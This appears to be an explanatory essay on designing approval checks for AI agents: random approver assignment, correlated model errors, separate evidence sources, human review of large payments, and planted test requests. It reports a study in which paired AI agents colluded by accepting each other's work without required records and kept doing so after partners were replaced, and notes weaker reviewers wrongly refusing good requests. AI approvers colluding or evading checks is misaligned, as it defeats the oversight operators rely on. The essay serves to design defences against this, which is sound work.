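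Approvers shouldn't choose which requests they review. At academic conferences, groups of researchers can agree to review one another's papers favourably. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026), a model of peer review, finds that random assignment protects better against this as the number of submissions grows, but that letting reviewers bid for papers removes the added protection. Agents that pick requests from a shared queue could undermine random selection in the same way.

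The RGL250, an older hand-held payment device, combined changing approvers with fixed teams. According to Nash and Poland, several thousand were in use. Each payment required one approval from the Green team and one from the Yellow team. The device recognised up to 12 officers, and each morning two managers activated one or two from each team. Two dishonest officers could therefore complete a payment together only if they were in different teams and active on the same day.

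If each team had six officers and the managers picked one from each at random, a particular pair would be active together on one day in 36. But the officers knew each morning who was active, so a dishonest pair could wait for their day, which would take about seven working weeks on average. Selecting approvers after each request arrives removes this advantage. The arrangement also depended on the managers, who could be officers themselves, and in small branches one manager could hold two identities.

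Choosing approvers at random protects against collusion between particular approvers, but not against mistakes they all share. If 20 approvers run on the same model with the same instructions, it hardly matters which two the system picks.

Replacing an approver may also leave the problem in place. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) replaced one agent in each of several pairs that had started accepting each other's work without the required record. When the agents' rewards stopped, the new agents never accepted work without the record, but the remaining agents still did so in 56% to 99% of their verdicts, depending on the model. When the rewards continued, joint acceptance returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs where the new agent was a different model. Clearing both agents' memories ended the behaviour, at least when the rewards had stopped. A company that rotates its AI approvers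 should therefore also limit what they remember from earlier cases and change how it grades them.

### What should differ between the reviewers?

A log can easily check that one approval came from each of two teams. Write green(*p*) and yellow(*q*) for membership of the teams:

ALWAYS ∀*c*: release(*c*) → ∃*p*, *q*: green(*p*) ∧ yellow(*q*) ∧ ONCE approve(*p*, *c*) ∧ ONCE approve(*q*, *c*)

The benefit depends on how the teams differ. Using models from different developers may not make their errors more independent. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different developers, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's own models.

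Pairing a frontier model with a much weaker open-weight one reduced the correlation to 0.07. The frontier models were wrong in about 11% of pairs on average and the open-weight models in about 34%. With these figures, the formula gives a joint error rate of 4.8%, compared with 5.5% for two frontier models. So the weaker partner is slightly more useful for catching errors, although it makes about three times as many itself. It would probably also refuse many good requests, which someone would have to deal with.

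Giving the reviewers different information seems more promising. Two models that read the same perfect forgery will both miss it, however differently they work. If one reads the invoice and the other checks the warehouse's delivery records, the forger has to falsify both. Clark and Wilson relied on the same idea in their example of the chairs. None of the studies above measured how much separate sources lower *r*, but access to evidence clearly matters. Some agents in Cahyono's study had been accepting work without the record. After they were told that complete records could now be sent, they accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work.

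A human reviewer can bring information that no agent has, such as what a supplier said on the phone. To use it, a company should ask people about only a few decisions and give them enough context. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. This suggests that people read plans more closely, but it is weak evidence of better checking, because some of the rejected plans were presumably unappealing rather than dangerous. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review actions when they make high-stakes changes to live systems. For payments, a person could approve the few transfers above 40,000 euros and agents could approve the rest.

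### Is a correlated second check still worth having?

A second approval is usually worth having if the check takes few resources. At *r* = 0.6, the second reviewer stops 36 of the 100 bad requests that the first would have let through. Kohli's data show the same effect with more judges. A single model was wrong on about 32% of the items, but all nine were wrong at once on only 5%.

Kohli also found that the panel's majority vote was little or no better than its best single member. This is less of a concern for a two-approver rule, because either reviewer can block a payment, whereas in a majority vote weaker judges can outvote a better one. Adding a reviewer therefore can't let more bad requests through, as long as the first reviewer's behaviour stays the same.

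The second reviewer also helps with failures that affect only one reviewer, such as a stolen credential or a hidden instruction that only one of them reads. A correlation measured on ordinary mistakes is weak evidence about these cases.

One drawback of requiring more approvals is that reviewers refuse more legitimate requests. All nine models were right on only 29% of Kohli's items, so a rule that required nine approvals would probably block a great deal of legitimate work. Correlation between reviewers' errors reduces this problem. If each of two reviewers wrongly refuses 5% of good requests, together they block 9.8% if their errors are independent and 6.9% if their errors have a correlation of 0.6.

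The more serious risk is that each reviewer takes less care because there is another one. If this raised both miss rates from 10% to 15%, with *r* still at 0.6, the pair would jointly miss 9.9% of bad requests. Two reviewers would then give about the same protection as one careful reviewer. The approval log would not show the change, but the company could detect it by using planted requests to test each reviewer both alone and as part of the pair.
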